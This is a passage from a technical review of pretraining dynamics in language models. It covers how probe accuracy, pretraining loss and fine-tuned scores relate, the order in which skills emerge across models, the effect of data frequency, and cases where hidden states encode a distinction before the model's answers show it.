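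Their probes covered ten linguistic tasks, such as finding parts of speech and working out which words refer to the same person. They rescaled each task's scores so that the worst model, usually an untrained one, got 0 and the best got 1, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. On that curve, models make 90% of the possible improvement with fewer than 20 million words and gain little after 100 million. The pattern on BLiMP was similar. With 100 million words, the models came within nine points of human accuracy, and the remaining 29.9 billion words raised their accuracy by only six more points.

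Fine-tuning gave a very different result. Zhang and colleagues used five tasks, including RTE and a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. On most of them, the fitted curve rose fastest beyond 1 billion words, and only one showed a possible sign of levelling off at 30 billion.

They offer two explanations. The tasks may depend on commonsense knowledge, which takes more text to learn. In support, performance on the one probe task designed to test common sense improved appreciably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Alternatively, a model may represent a linguistic feature long before fine-tuning can make good use of it. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

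The figure of 1 billion words is uncertain. Only one model, RoBERTa-base, was trained on more than that, so the curve's shape between 1 billion and 30 billion words depends heavily on its results. RoBERTa-base's training text also included news and web pages, while the smaller models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books. Some of its advantage may come from that variety.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the variety of text matters. They pretrained other RoBERTa models on 4 and 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia, and the final probe scores differed little. Adding news and stories, for 36 gigabytes in total, improved every kind of knowledge they tested. Zhang and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with T5, another language model, in which every version trained for the same number of updates. Versions trained on about 500 million words did about as well on tasks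 like these as versions trained on 34 billion. If that holds more widely, repeating text is a reasonable substitute for new text, and the number of updates matters more than the results from the 12 smaller RoBERTa models (the MiniBERTas) suggest. Training of the MiniBERTas stopped when they no longer improved on held-out text, so the ones with less text probably had fewer updates too.

### Why word prediction helps with classification

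A model that tracks a review's sentiment can better predict the review's next words. Saunshi and colleagues formalise this by treating classification as sentence completion. When a film review is followed by "This movie is", the next word is likely to be "great" if the review is favourable and "boring" if it is not.

They tested the idea on GPT-2 by training classifiers on the probabilities of a few chosen words, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

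| What the classifier uses | Film reviews, 2 classes (%) | AG News, 4 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one word or symbol per class | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| Probabilities of 14 relevant words | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Final hidden state | 87.5 | 90.7 |
| Final hidden state, after fine-tuning | 91.4 | 94.5 |

For film reviews, the two symbols in the first row were a smiling and a frowning emoticon. Using fourteen words was enough to score within five points of using the full hidden state. Adding "This movie is" raised the 14-word score to 85.4%.

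The theory turns this into a guarantee. For a text *s*, let *p\*(s)* be the list of true probabilities of every possible next word, and *p(s)* the model's estimates. A linear classifier on these probabilities computes *v · p(s)*, with one weight in *v* for each word. Suppose some choice of weights, none larger than *B* in size, would achieve a classification loss of τ if it could use the true probabilities. Then the best classifier on the model's estimates has a loss of at most

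$$\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here ε is the gap between the model's word-prediction loss and the lowest possible loss, and γ measures how well the pretraining text covers the task. If texts like the task's make up a thousandth of the pretraining text, γ is 0.001.

The proof has three steps:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[(v\cdot(p-p^*))^2\big]}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[(v\cdot(p-p^*))^2\big]}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

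First, the classification loss cannot change by more than the classifier's score does, so the extra loss from using *p* instead of *p\** is at most the typical error in that score, which is the expression on the left. Second, in the worst case, the model makes all its errors on texts like the task's, and the average squared error on those texts is 1/γ times the average over the pretraining text. Third, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far two sets of probabilities can differ when their losses are close.

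For example, with *B* = 1, γ = 1 and ε = 0.02, the extra loss is at most 0.2. Cutting ε to a quarter, 0.005, halves this limit to 0.1. But if γ is 0.001, the limit at ε = 0.02 is 6.3, which is too high to be useful, because a classifier that scores every text zero has a hinge loss of only 1 (hinge loss is one of the losses the theorem covers). A large *B* also weakens the guarantee. If the relevant words share 5% of the probability, their weights have to be at least 20 for the score to reach 1, which makes the limit 20 times larger. This suggests that adding "This movie is" helps because it moves probability onto the words that matter, so smaller weights are enough.

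Saunshi and colleagues also tested the relationship on checkpoints. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on film reviews and on Amazon product reviews. At each checkpoint they measured the word-prediction loss *x* and the loss *y* of a sentiment classifier, and fitted

$$y\approx a\sqrt{x-b}+c$$

The points followed this curve to some extent, but many smooth curves would fit with three constants to adjust, so the fit is weak support for a square root in particular. The theorem also sets only an upper limit, and the classifier can do much better than that limit at any checkpoint, so the theorem can't be used to predict when a task's score will level off.

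The theory also explains less about the model's hidden states than about its word probabilities. The classifier in the checkpoint test used an average of word vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. A version of the theorem holds for this average. On film reviews, the average from the pretrained GPT-2 gives 83.3% accuracy, against 87.5% for the hidden state itself, a difference that Saunshi and colleagues don't explain.

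### When the loss and the task score diverge

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that two models can give words the same probabilities but not be equally good for classification. They generated text from artificial languages with known rules, so they could calculate the true probability of every word and, from that, the lowest loss any model could reach. In one of these languages, each sentence is generated from a tree of hidden symbols, and the classification task is to identify which of 50 symbols is at a given place in the tree.

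In masked-word models trained on this text, linear-probe accuracy kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off. In the most closely tracked experiments, it rose by 1.6% on the tree language and by 4.0% on a simpler one. The same pattern appeared on QNLI after a model was pretrained on text written by another language model, but that was a single run.

They also compared three sources of features for the tree language, all with nearly the same loss.

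| Source of features | Pretraining loss | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained model | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Model trained to be bad at the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| The true word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The second row comes from a model whose pretraining loss included an extra term that rewarded making the tasks harder to solve from its hidden states. The third row is the strongest evidence against an account based only on probabilities. The true probabilities have the best possible loss, yet a linear probe does worse on them than on an ordinary model's hidden states, so the hidden states must make the symbols easier to extract.

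Liu, Xie and colleagues think flatness explains the late gains. Many settings of the weights give the same minimal loss, but at some of them a small change to the weights raises the loss sharply and at others it hardly matters. Because each batch is a random sample, the updates keep jostling the weights even after the loss has stopped falling. The team proved that, with a simple optimizer and very small steps, the weights θ drift along the set of minima according to

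$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac{1}{4}\,\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2L(\theta)\big]$$

The trace, Tr[∇²*L*], adds up how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The subscript Γ restricts the movement to weights with minimal loss, so the model moves towards flatter regions among those weights. In the experiments, accuracy rose as the trace fell. On a third task, the normal model had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7%, while the model trained to do badly had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2%. These experiments show only a correlation, but there is a proof for a much simpler artificial language of matching brackets that the flattest solution has the features the task needs.

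The result may not carry over directly to ordinary pretraining. Liu, Xie and colleagues say that reaching the lowest possible loss on real, large-scale text is not currently practical. In the RoBERTa run, the loss began to level off at about step 50,000, well before the marks for CoLA and SST-2, but it was still falling. The later gains on those tasks could come from this slow, continued improvement in word prediction.

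Pretraining loss can also fall while task scores stay the same. *UltraBERT* (2026) follows two masked-word models, with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters, through pretraining and fine-tunes their checkpoints on GLUE and on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. The scores stopped improving as the models saw more text, and they did not directly track the pretraining loss. ALBERT's scores plateaued in much the same way, though the larger UltraBERT model is about a hundred times ALBERT's size.

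Next-word models may not level off in the same way. *UltraBERT* also compares the 1.3-billion-parameter masked-word model with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter next-word model, on six benchmarks. After further training on multiple-choice questions, later checkpoints of the masked-word model did no better than earlier ones, while SmolLM2's kept improving. The study concludes that masked-word models reach a limit beyond which more pretraining doesn't help. One pair of models is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since the two differ in size as well as in how they learn. But the result is a reason not to assume that Pythia or OLMo will level off as early as ALBERT and RoBERTa did.

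## Which distinctions are learned first, and do different models learn them in the same order?

Language models trained to predict the next word learn to copy text and to match simple pronouns to names early in pretraining. They learn to change word endings later, and to translate words or chain several operations later still. Models that differ in size and training text learn these skills in roughly the same order. However, the agreement is strong only when a skill counts as learned once a model reaches a fixed accuracy that is the same for every model, and it is much weaker when the threshold is a share of each model's own best score.

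### One rough order in ten models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* tested OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming the capital of Afghanistan. The other 38 are composites, which chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING" or translating "hola" and spelling the result backwards ("olleh"). Each prompt includes solved examples, and only the exact answer counts. Most of the tasks ask for a word rather than a class, so they show when a model can use a distinction, such as singular versus plural, but not when it learns the distinction.

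For each pair of models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by onset at 80% accuracy and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations average 0.81. They range from 0.64, between the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and the smallest Pythia model, to 0.93, among the three larger OLMo models.

The paper describes nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but it reports 45 because the correlations also include the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has duplicate checkpoints. Including it makes little difference here, since the 36 correlations that don't involve it average 0.82.

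Model size seems to matter at least as much as model family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model agrees more closely with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model (0.92) than with the largest OLMo 2 model (0.72).

### Why the threshold matters

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four definitions of onset, using 36 pairs.

| Onset is the first checkpoint with | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
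|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, kept up for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

They argue that a model can really do the task once it passes a fixed threshold, while a weak model can pass a relative threshold and still do badly. That is a good reason to distrust the lower two rows.

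However, the way they rank failures inflates the upper two rows. All the tasks a model never learns share last place, so two models agree whenever they fail the same tasks. Suppose two models both fail five of ten tasks and learn the other five in unrelated orders:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 each |
| Rank in model B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 each |

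The rank correlation is 0.86 across all ten tasks but zero across the five that are learned. In the actual study, twelve composite tasks end with spelling a word backwards, and models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. Shared failures could also explain why the learning orders of similarly sized models match so well. Calculating the correlation over only the tasks that both models learn would separate agreement in order from agreement in difficulty.

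Some tests are also very short. The three simple logic tasks have 12 questions each, with answers such as true or false. A model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least ten right. Over 20 checkpoints, it has about a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once, if the guesses are independent. The second row of the table guards against high scores that come from guessing.

### Composite tasks and their parts

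In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than either of the tasks it combines. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both.

Much of this result follows from the scoring, though it looks like evidence that models build complex skills from simpler ones. If a model gets 85% on each of two operations and its errors are independent, it gets 72% on tasks that require both. The composite then misses the 80% threshold even if the model didn't learn the skills in sequence. A composite that the model never learns also counts as following its parts.

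All three cases in which a composite task came before both of its parts involve finding a first letter. The inputs may explain this, because the example for the simple task is a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree"), whereas the composite tasks start from a single word or name, which may be easier.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a composite's learning curve from the model's hidden states. For nearly all the models, they represented each task by a vector: the average hidden state at the end of prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted the accuracy *a_c(t)* on a held-out composite *c* as a blend of the other tasks' curves:

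$$\hat a_c(t)=\sum_j \beta_j\,a_j(t),\qquad \beta=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_c$$

Here *K* contains the similarities among the other tasks' vectors, *k_c* contains their similarities to the held-out task's vector, and λ limits the size of the weights β. The weights are the same at every checkpoint, so the blend works only if tasks with similar vectors have similar curves.

On 26 held-out composites, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape scores well even if its height is wrong. Most learning curves rise, so a fairly high correlation is easy to get. Predictions for the smallest Pythia model had an R² of 0.68 but were off by almost 20 percentage points on average.

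The predictions also depend heavily on other composites. When the blend could use only simple tasks, the error grew for every model, by 13.5 points on average. A task such as translating French into English capitals closely resembles another composite (the same translation from capitals to lower case), and their curves probably rise together because both need the translation. The vectors come from prompts that the model answers correctly, so the method can only reconstruct how a model learned a skill it already has, not forecast one it still lacks.

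### Truth, toxicity and stereotypes in Amber

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, looked at distinctions that a content filter might need. They trained a linear probe on each of the 32 layers of Amber's 360 checkpoints, using the hidden state of the last token. For each of five properties, the probes had to tell two kinds of text apart:

| Property | Distinction |
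|---|---|
| Reliability | True and false answers to questions |
| Toxicity | Toxic and benign statements about minority groups |
| Privacy | Statements that do and don't violate someone's privacy |
| Fairness | Stereotyped statements and others |
| Robustness | Sentences from film reviews, with and without randomly changed capitals |

For all five properties, probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated until the end. It was highest in the middle layers. Qian and colleagues plot the curves but don't calculate when each rise began, so their results suggest that all five properties are learned early but don't establish an order. The properties also differ in how much the model must learn to represent them. Random capitals change the tokens themselves, so a probe may detect them with little help from pretraining.

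A second experiment suggests that at least one of these features changes little once it has formed. Qian and colleagues took the checkpoint from halfway through Amber's pretraining and subtracted its average hidden state for false answers from its average for true ones. They added the resulting direction to the hidden states of AmberChat, a chat model made from the finished Amber, as it generated text. AmberChat's score for answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 0.37 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 when they used a direction taken from AmberChat itself. The intervention had side effects, including lowering accuracy at recognising stereotypes from 54% to 50%.

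Their two-phase account of training comes from a different measurement. They estimated how strongly a layer's hidden states depend on the labels and on the input text, using the first layer's output to represent the text. Across the released checkpoints, dependence on the input only fell. But when they retrained the model from random weights up to the first checkpoint, saving copies along the way, they found an earlier period in which it rose. Dependence on the labels generally rose throughout. They call the short first phase "fitting" and the long second phase, in which the model discards information irrelevant to the labels, "compression".

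The "fitting" phase therefore took place within the first 3.5 billion of Amber's 1.26 trillion tokens. The evidence for compression is weaker. The estimator, HSIC, measures statistical dependence using the distances between hidden states, so rescaling those states can change the result even if the model discards no information. Pretraining also uses no trustworthiness labels, so it favors discarding only information that doesn't help predict words, whether or not that information matters for the labels.

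### Word forms and word meanings

Models learn some grammatical distinctions very early. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms in 32 hand-written pairs, such as "I love books." and "I love book." In Pythia models, the preference for correct forms starts to grow before about 100 million tokens, or roughly step 48, and levels off between 1 and 10 billion tokens. GPT-2 models show a similar pattern. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 also level off, but their first trained checkpoints come too late to show when the preference starts to grow.

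The study concludes that models learn word forms before word meanings. In Pythia, what it calls semantic learning starts well after 1 billion tokens and levels off only after 100 billion. But it measures semantics by how similar a word's vector at a given checkpoint is to its final vector. This shows when the vectors stop changing, not when they first distinguish one meaning from another. A model could separate "happy" from "sad" early and keep changing both vectors for the rest of training.

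The results from OLMo 3 strengthen this doubt. Its vectors settle after about 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as Pythia's, but both models' vectors settle about a third of the way through training (2 of 5.9 trillion tokens and 100 of 300 billion). If learning meanings took a certain amount of text, the vectors should settle after similar numbers of tokens in both models, so the measure seems to reflect the length of the run instead. The RoBERTa study, whose tests compared right and wrong answers, gives better evidence that models learn grammar before factual knowledge.

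The results on individual pairs show how much common wordings matter. All the models prefer "This book is my." to "This book is mine.", which the study attributes to the frequency of "is my" in the training text. The two smallest Pythia models learn "Does he see you?" but fail on "He sees you." The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model prefers "happy" to "happiness" in "Smiles indicate happiness.", although the 410-million and 1-billion models get it right. There is therefore no single point in training when a model learns "morphology", because each model learns some uses of a rule and not others.

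### How often the evidence occurs

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured the effect of frequency directly. They studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country to its largest city or a musician to an instrument. For each type of fact, or relation, they fitted a linear map from the hidden state *s* of the subject to the hidden state *o* from which the model predicts the object:

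$$o\approx Ws+b$$

The researchers tested the map by using it to edit the hidden state, for example changing the state for "Miles Davis" so that the model should answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Causality is the share of these edits that succeed. It is a stricter test than probe accuracy because the model's answer has to change.

Merullo and colleagues then counted how often the subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight checkpoints of two OLMo models. The correlation between causality and the logarithm of this count was 0.82. Causality correlated less strongly with counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59), so training on "France" and "Paris" together helps a model more than training often on either one.

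The linear map worked nearly perfectly, with mean causality over 0.9, when the average count was above a threshold. The threshold was 1,097 for GPT-J (an older model with 6 billion parameters), 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B. The paper's abstract swaps the figures for GPT-J and OLMo-7B. Relations with high enough counts already had good maps after 41 billion tokens, so frequency mattered more than the stage of training.

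A threshold of this kind implies an onset. If a pair occurs *c* times, evenly spread over a run of *T* tokens, and the model needs *n* occurrences, the onset comes after

$$t^*=\frac{nT}{c}$$

OLMo-7B forms a linear map for a relation once the relation's pairs have occurred about 2,000 times on average, and its last checkpoint in the study comes after about 2 trillion tokens. A relation whose pairs occur 40,000 times on average over the whole run would reach that threshold after 100 billion tokens, and one with 4,000 occurrences would reach it after 1 trillion. Stars and their constellations occur together only about 21 times in the run, so at that rate the model would need 190 trillion tokens to form the map.

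The formula also suggests why different models might learn facts in the same order. A smaller model has a larger *n*, which delays every onset by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. If different collections of web text mention the same things in similar proportions, the order will be similar across model families too. This extrapolates from three models and 24 relations, and the relations differ in more than frequency. But it fits Liu and colleagues' results, where the timing varies more than the order.

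The threshold applies to the linear map and may not apply to the accuracy of the model's answers. Given five solved examples, OLMo-7B names the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but its causality for that relation is only 44%, so it must be using something other than one linear map for all the stars. In a few other cases, the map came before accurate answers. For the relation between dishes and countries, causality had reached 65% when accuracy was only 42%.

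### Test items that start level and then diverge

It is much harder to count the evidence for a feature such as sentiment, which writers can express in countless ways. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, tried a measure that doesn't depend on exact wording. They used eight models with the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. For each test question, they calculated every model's average loss per token, *L*, on the question with its correct answer. They then divided the standard deviation of the eight losses by their mean:

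$$\text{variability}=\frac{\text{sd}(L_{2017},\dots,L_{2024})}{\text{mean}(L_{2017},\dots,L_{2024})}$$

The score measures how unevenly the models from different years predict the text, not how often the knowledge appears. Su and colleagues confirmed this with small models trained on artificial data. When they moved the evidence for each answer into particular "years" without changing the total number of occurrences, the average score rose from 0.23 to 0.35. A common fact that comes and goes can therefore have a higher score than a rare fact that appears steadily.

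They scored 16,239 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks at checkpoints of six models, including two from Pythia and two from OLMo. They then compared the most variable third of the questions with the least variable third, matched for length, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect score. At the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, after 0.5 and 2 billion tokens, the most variable questions were 0.8 points behind, which is about level. At the end of training they were 7.3 points ahead on average, or about 5.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on questions with four options, and they led in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

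Part of the gap is due to difficulty. The score is the standard deviation divided by the mean loss, so items that are easier to predict get a higher score for the same spread. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives a score of 0.05 if the mean loss is 2, but 0.10 if it is 1. Adjusting for mean loss cuts the gap to 3.7 points, and also adjusting for how well the eight models answer each question cuts it to 1.4. With the adjustment for mean loss alone, 6.9 points remain on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and the two ARC benchmarks of school science questions, while almost none of the gap remains on the three benchmarks that rely more on common sense.

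In a smaller analysis from the same study, Su and colleagues counted how often short word sequences ending in the correct answer appeared in a sample of OLMo-7B's training text. They then measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer grew between 83 billion and 2.46 trillion tokens. A low count was the best predictor of late growth, as one would expect if models learn common facts before rare ones. But the counts explained only about 2% of the variation between items, and the variability score added about 0.1%. Frequency has a clear effect when averaged over a whole relation, as in Merullo and colleagues' study, but it is a poor predictor of when a model will learn a particular answer.

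### Is "simple before complex" more than "frequent before rare"?

Another common explanation is that neural networks learn simple patterns first. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes evidence that language models match the frequencies of short token sequences early in training and fit more complex structure later. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) found that most features begin to form around one point in training, and that more complex patterns form later.

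Frequency alone predicts much of this, because a longer pattern such as "is my book" can't occur more often than a shorter one inside it, such as "is my". The effects of ordinary measures of difficulty are also hard to separate. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) scored training texts by the frequency of their words, the age at which people learn those words and the variety of their verbs. All three scores correlated with the trained models' loss on the texts (0.73, 0.62 and 0.76), so a late onset on difficult text doesn't show which of the three caused the delay.

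The two explanations, simplicity and frequency, make different predictions when one factor stays fixed. The relations in Merullo and colleagues' study all link a subject to an object, yet their linear maps form at different times depending on frequency. Simplicity doesn't predict that difference unless "simple" just means "common".

Copying is better evidence for the simplicity explanation. In one of Liu and colleagues' prompts, the model has to repeat "gTpigTHK", a string it has probably never seen, yet copying is still among the first tasks that models learn. Frequency could also explain this, since repetition in general is very common in text, but that explanation depends on choosing what to count after seeing the result. The simplicity explanation has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues note that definitions of simplicity are often vague and that existing ones don't measure a task's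 complexity. Researchers can use either explanation to make real predictions only if they choose the measure before looking at the learning curves.

A third possibility is that some skills are prerequisites for others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists accounts in which models learn skills in order of frequency, and others in which learning one skill helps a model learn the next. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, provide some evidence that earlier skills help with later ones. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, and then on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They trained a second model with the same design on only the web pages. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model with logic training reached an average of 80% about 36 billion tokens sooner. It finished at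 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other model.

Both models were trained on the same web text, so the frequency of words and facts cannot explain the difference. Extra training alone cannot explain it either, because a model first trained on sorting and set operations for a similar number of tokens finished at 76.8%. The size of the advantage is less certain. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of the specially prepared models had learned, which favours those models. And since the ordinary model finished below 80%, it must have reached that threshold and then dropped back, so the 36-billion-token figure depends on where a noisy curve crossed it.

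The result shows that frequency in the text doesn't determine when learning begins, but it leaves open whether simplicity has its own effect. To test that, researchers would have to train models on text in which a one-step rule and a two-step rule occur equally often, and see whether the models still learn the two-step rule later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers rarely control training data this way at realistic scales because of the cost.

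## Can a model contain the needed features before its answers show them?

Researchers have closely measured at least one case in which a model contained the needed features before its answers showed them. By step 512 of Pythia's pretraining, a linear probe can tell from the hidden states whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, but the model's choice between "is" and "are" is still no better than chance. The model's choices catch up by about step 1,000. Some tasks seem to have much longer gaps, but that evidence comes from fine-tuning, which can also teach a model something it did not learn in pretraining.

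### Tasks that stay flat until fine-tuning

Sun and Dredze scored eight checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, from step 1,000 to the end of pretraining, before and after fine-tuning. With few-shot prompting, scores on some tasks, such as HellaSwag (picking the most sensible continuation of a passage), rose early and levelled off by step 342,000, a little under halfway through the run. Scores on the rest, including MNLI, never rose, however many examples the prompt contained. Fine-tuning raised the final checkpoint's MNLI score from chance level to 79.2%.

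Later checkpoints did better on MNLI after fine-tuning, even though their few-shot scores were no higher. Sun and Dredze conclude that pretraining was improving the model in a way that did not show without fine-tuning. On HellaSwag, fine-tuning did not help any checkpoint, including early ones that did poorly.

The paper makes two statements about timing that conflict. One is that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning than later ones. The other is that the benefit keeps growing until about step 424,000. If a task's few-shot score is flat, its gain and its fine-tuned score must rise together, so both statements can't be true of the second group. The average gains in the paper's appendix settle the matter:

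| Step | Gain on tasks learned in pretraining (points) | Gain on tasks learned only in fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 18,000 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| 342,000 | 0.4 | 28.6 |
| 424,000 | 1.0 | 29.7 |
| 505,000 | 3.0 | 30.4 |
| 592,000 | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| 738,000 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Final | −0.5 | 29.0 |

Early checkpoints gain more than later ones only on tasks that the model learns in pretraining anyway, and those gains are small. On the other tasks, the gain grows almost fivefold and then levels off. The table has no checkpoint between steps 18,000 and 342,000, so most of that growth could have happened at any time in the first half of the run.

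The difference between MNLI and HellaSwag may partly reflect different fine-tuning. For MNLI, the researchers trained each checkpoint on 6,000 MNLI examples. For HellaSwag, they used TÜLU, a general collection of instructions and answers. Performance on HellaSwag might also have improved with training on HellaSwag examples. But the kind of training can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also used TÜLU for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and BoolQ still belongs to the second group. The form of the task probably matters too. HellaSwag asks the model to choose a continuation, which is close to what it does in pretraining, whereas MNLI requires it to connect a relation between two sentences with a particular label word.

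All the checkpoint results come from one fairly small model. The researchers fine-tuned every checkpoint for the same number of passes through the data, although some may need more than others to reach their best score. They also didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so the dip at step 738,000 may be noise.

### How a word gets its score

A model can fail to express a distinction because its hidden states lack it or because its readout can't yet use it. The readout has one row of numbers for every word in the vocabulary. If *h* is the last hidden state and *w_v* is the row for word *v*, the word's score is *h · w_v*. Training changes both. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, split the change in a word's score between two checkpoints into three terms:

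$$h'\cdot w'_v-h\cdot w_v=(h'-h)\cdot w_v+h\cdot(w'_v-w_v)+(h'-h)\cdot(w'_v-w_v)$$

The primes mark the later checkpoint. The first term comes from the new hidden state, the second from the new readout row, and the third from the two changing together. A researcher who sees only the score cannot tell how much each term contributed.

The same expansion works for a choice between two words. Let *d* be the row for "are" minus the row for "is". The model prefers "are" when *h · d* is above zero. Here is an invented example with hidden states of two numbers:

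| Checkpoint | *h*, plural subject | *h*, singular subject | *d* | *h · d*, plural | *h · d*, singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−1, 0.5) | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Later | (3, 4) | (3, −4) | (−0.5, 1) | 2.5 | −5.5 |

The early checkpoint always answers "is", so it gets 50% if half the subjects are plural. But the second entry in its hidden state already separates singular from plural subjects perfectly, so a linear probe would get 100%. For plural subjects, *h · d* rises by 5, of which 1.5 comes from the first term, 2 from the second and 1.5 from the third. Neither change alone would have been enough to change the answer from "is", because *h · d* is −1 with the later hidden state and the early readout, and −0.5 with the early hidden state and the later readout.

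He et al. call information "available" if a linear probe can decode it from the last hidden state, and "natively expressed" if the model's readout scores the correct word higher than the incorrect one. They measure both as accuracies on the same kind of sentence. The accuracies can differ because a probe can use any direction in the hidden states, while the readout uses only *d*.

### Subject number in Pythia

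The simplest test has 320 prompts, such as "The keys to the cabinet", which combine 20 nouns, each in the singular and plural, with eight phrases that end in a singular noun. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, or always outputs "is", gets 50%. The researchers tested each probe on nouns outside its training set. Probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers in place of the hidden states, stayed near chance.

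The table shows results for this test and for harder ones, in percentages. "Answers" is the model's own choice between two words.

| Model and example prompt | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Answers, step 512 | Answers, step 2,000 | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60 | 93 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43 | 95 | 49 | 90 | 97 |
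| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45 | 97 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B, "The judge by the street" | 53 | 98 | 48 | 93 | 97 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56 | 100 | 22 | 55 | 79 |

In every row, the hidden states separate singular from plural subjects at step 512, but the answers do not yet reflect that distinction. This gap doesn't appear for every distinction. On sentences that need "herself" or "himself", the probe for the 6.9-billion-parameter model had reached only 63% by step 512, and then improved as the answers did.

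The probe's lead over the model's answers is short for the simple sentences. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the answers had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in the study. If the probe was not already accurate at step 256, it was therefore ahead by at most several hundred steps, or about a billion tokens. A study that places onsets to within tens of billions of tokens, such as the ten-model comparison by Liu and colleagues, is too coarse to detect this difference, but it matters for studies that date skills within the first one or two per cent of training.

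In the last row, by contrast, a probe can read the subject's number from the smaller model's hidden states almost perfectly from step 512, but the model's answers are still wrong about a fifth of the time when pretraining ends. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has a similar gap on these sentences at the end of training (100% for the probe, 75% for the answers), although its probe already scored 73% at step 0.

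A model can score 50% on any pair of label words even when its outputs differ between the two classes. In the invented example, the early checkpoint's score for "are" over "is" is −2.5 for plural subjects and −3.5 for singular ones, so it chooses "is" for both. He and colleagues count only which word scores higher, so part of the gap could come from a general preference for one verb form.

### Swapping readouts between checkpoints

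To find out whether the readout is holding a checkpoint back, the team decoded its hidden states with readouts from other checkpoints. With *W*⁽ˢ⁾ for the readout at step *s*, the scores are

$$\ell^{(t,s)}=h^{(t)}\,\big(W^{(s)}\big)^{\top}$$

The hidden state stays fixed, so any improvement must come from the readout.

For subject number in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, swapping in even the best readout from the other intermediate checkpoints left accuracy at chance at step 512. So the readout's slow development can't be the only reason for the gap. The hidden states probably had to change as well, as in the invented example, where neither change was enough alone.

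The final readout did help at a later point. On the 1-billion-parameter model's hidden states from step 1,000, it raised accuracy on the simple sentences from 80.0% to 92.5%. The obvious interpretation is that the hidden states were ready and the readout was not. But all the hidden states and all the readout rows could rotate together during training without changing a single score, so directions at two checkpoints may not be comparable. He and colleagues therefore rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, after centring both:

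$$R=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\big\lVert W^{(\text{final})}R-W^{(1000)}\big\rVert_F$$

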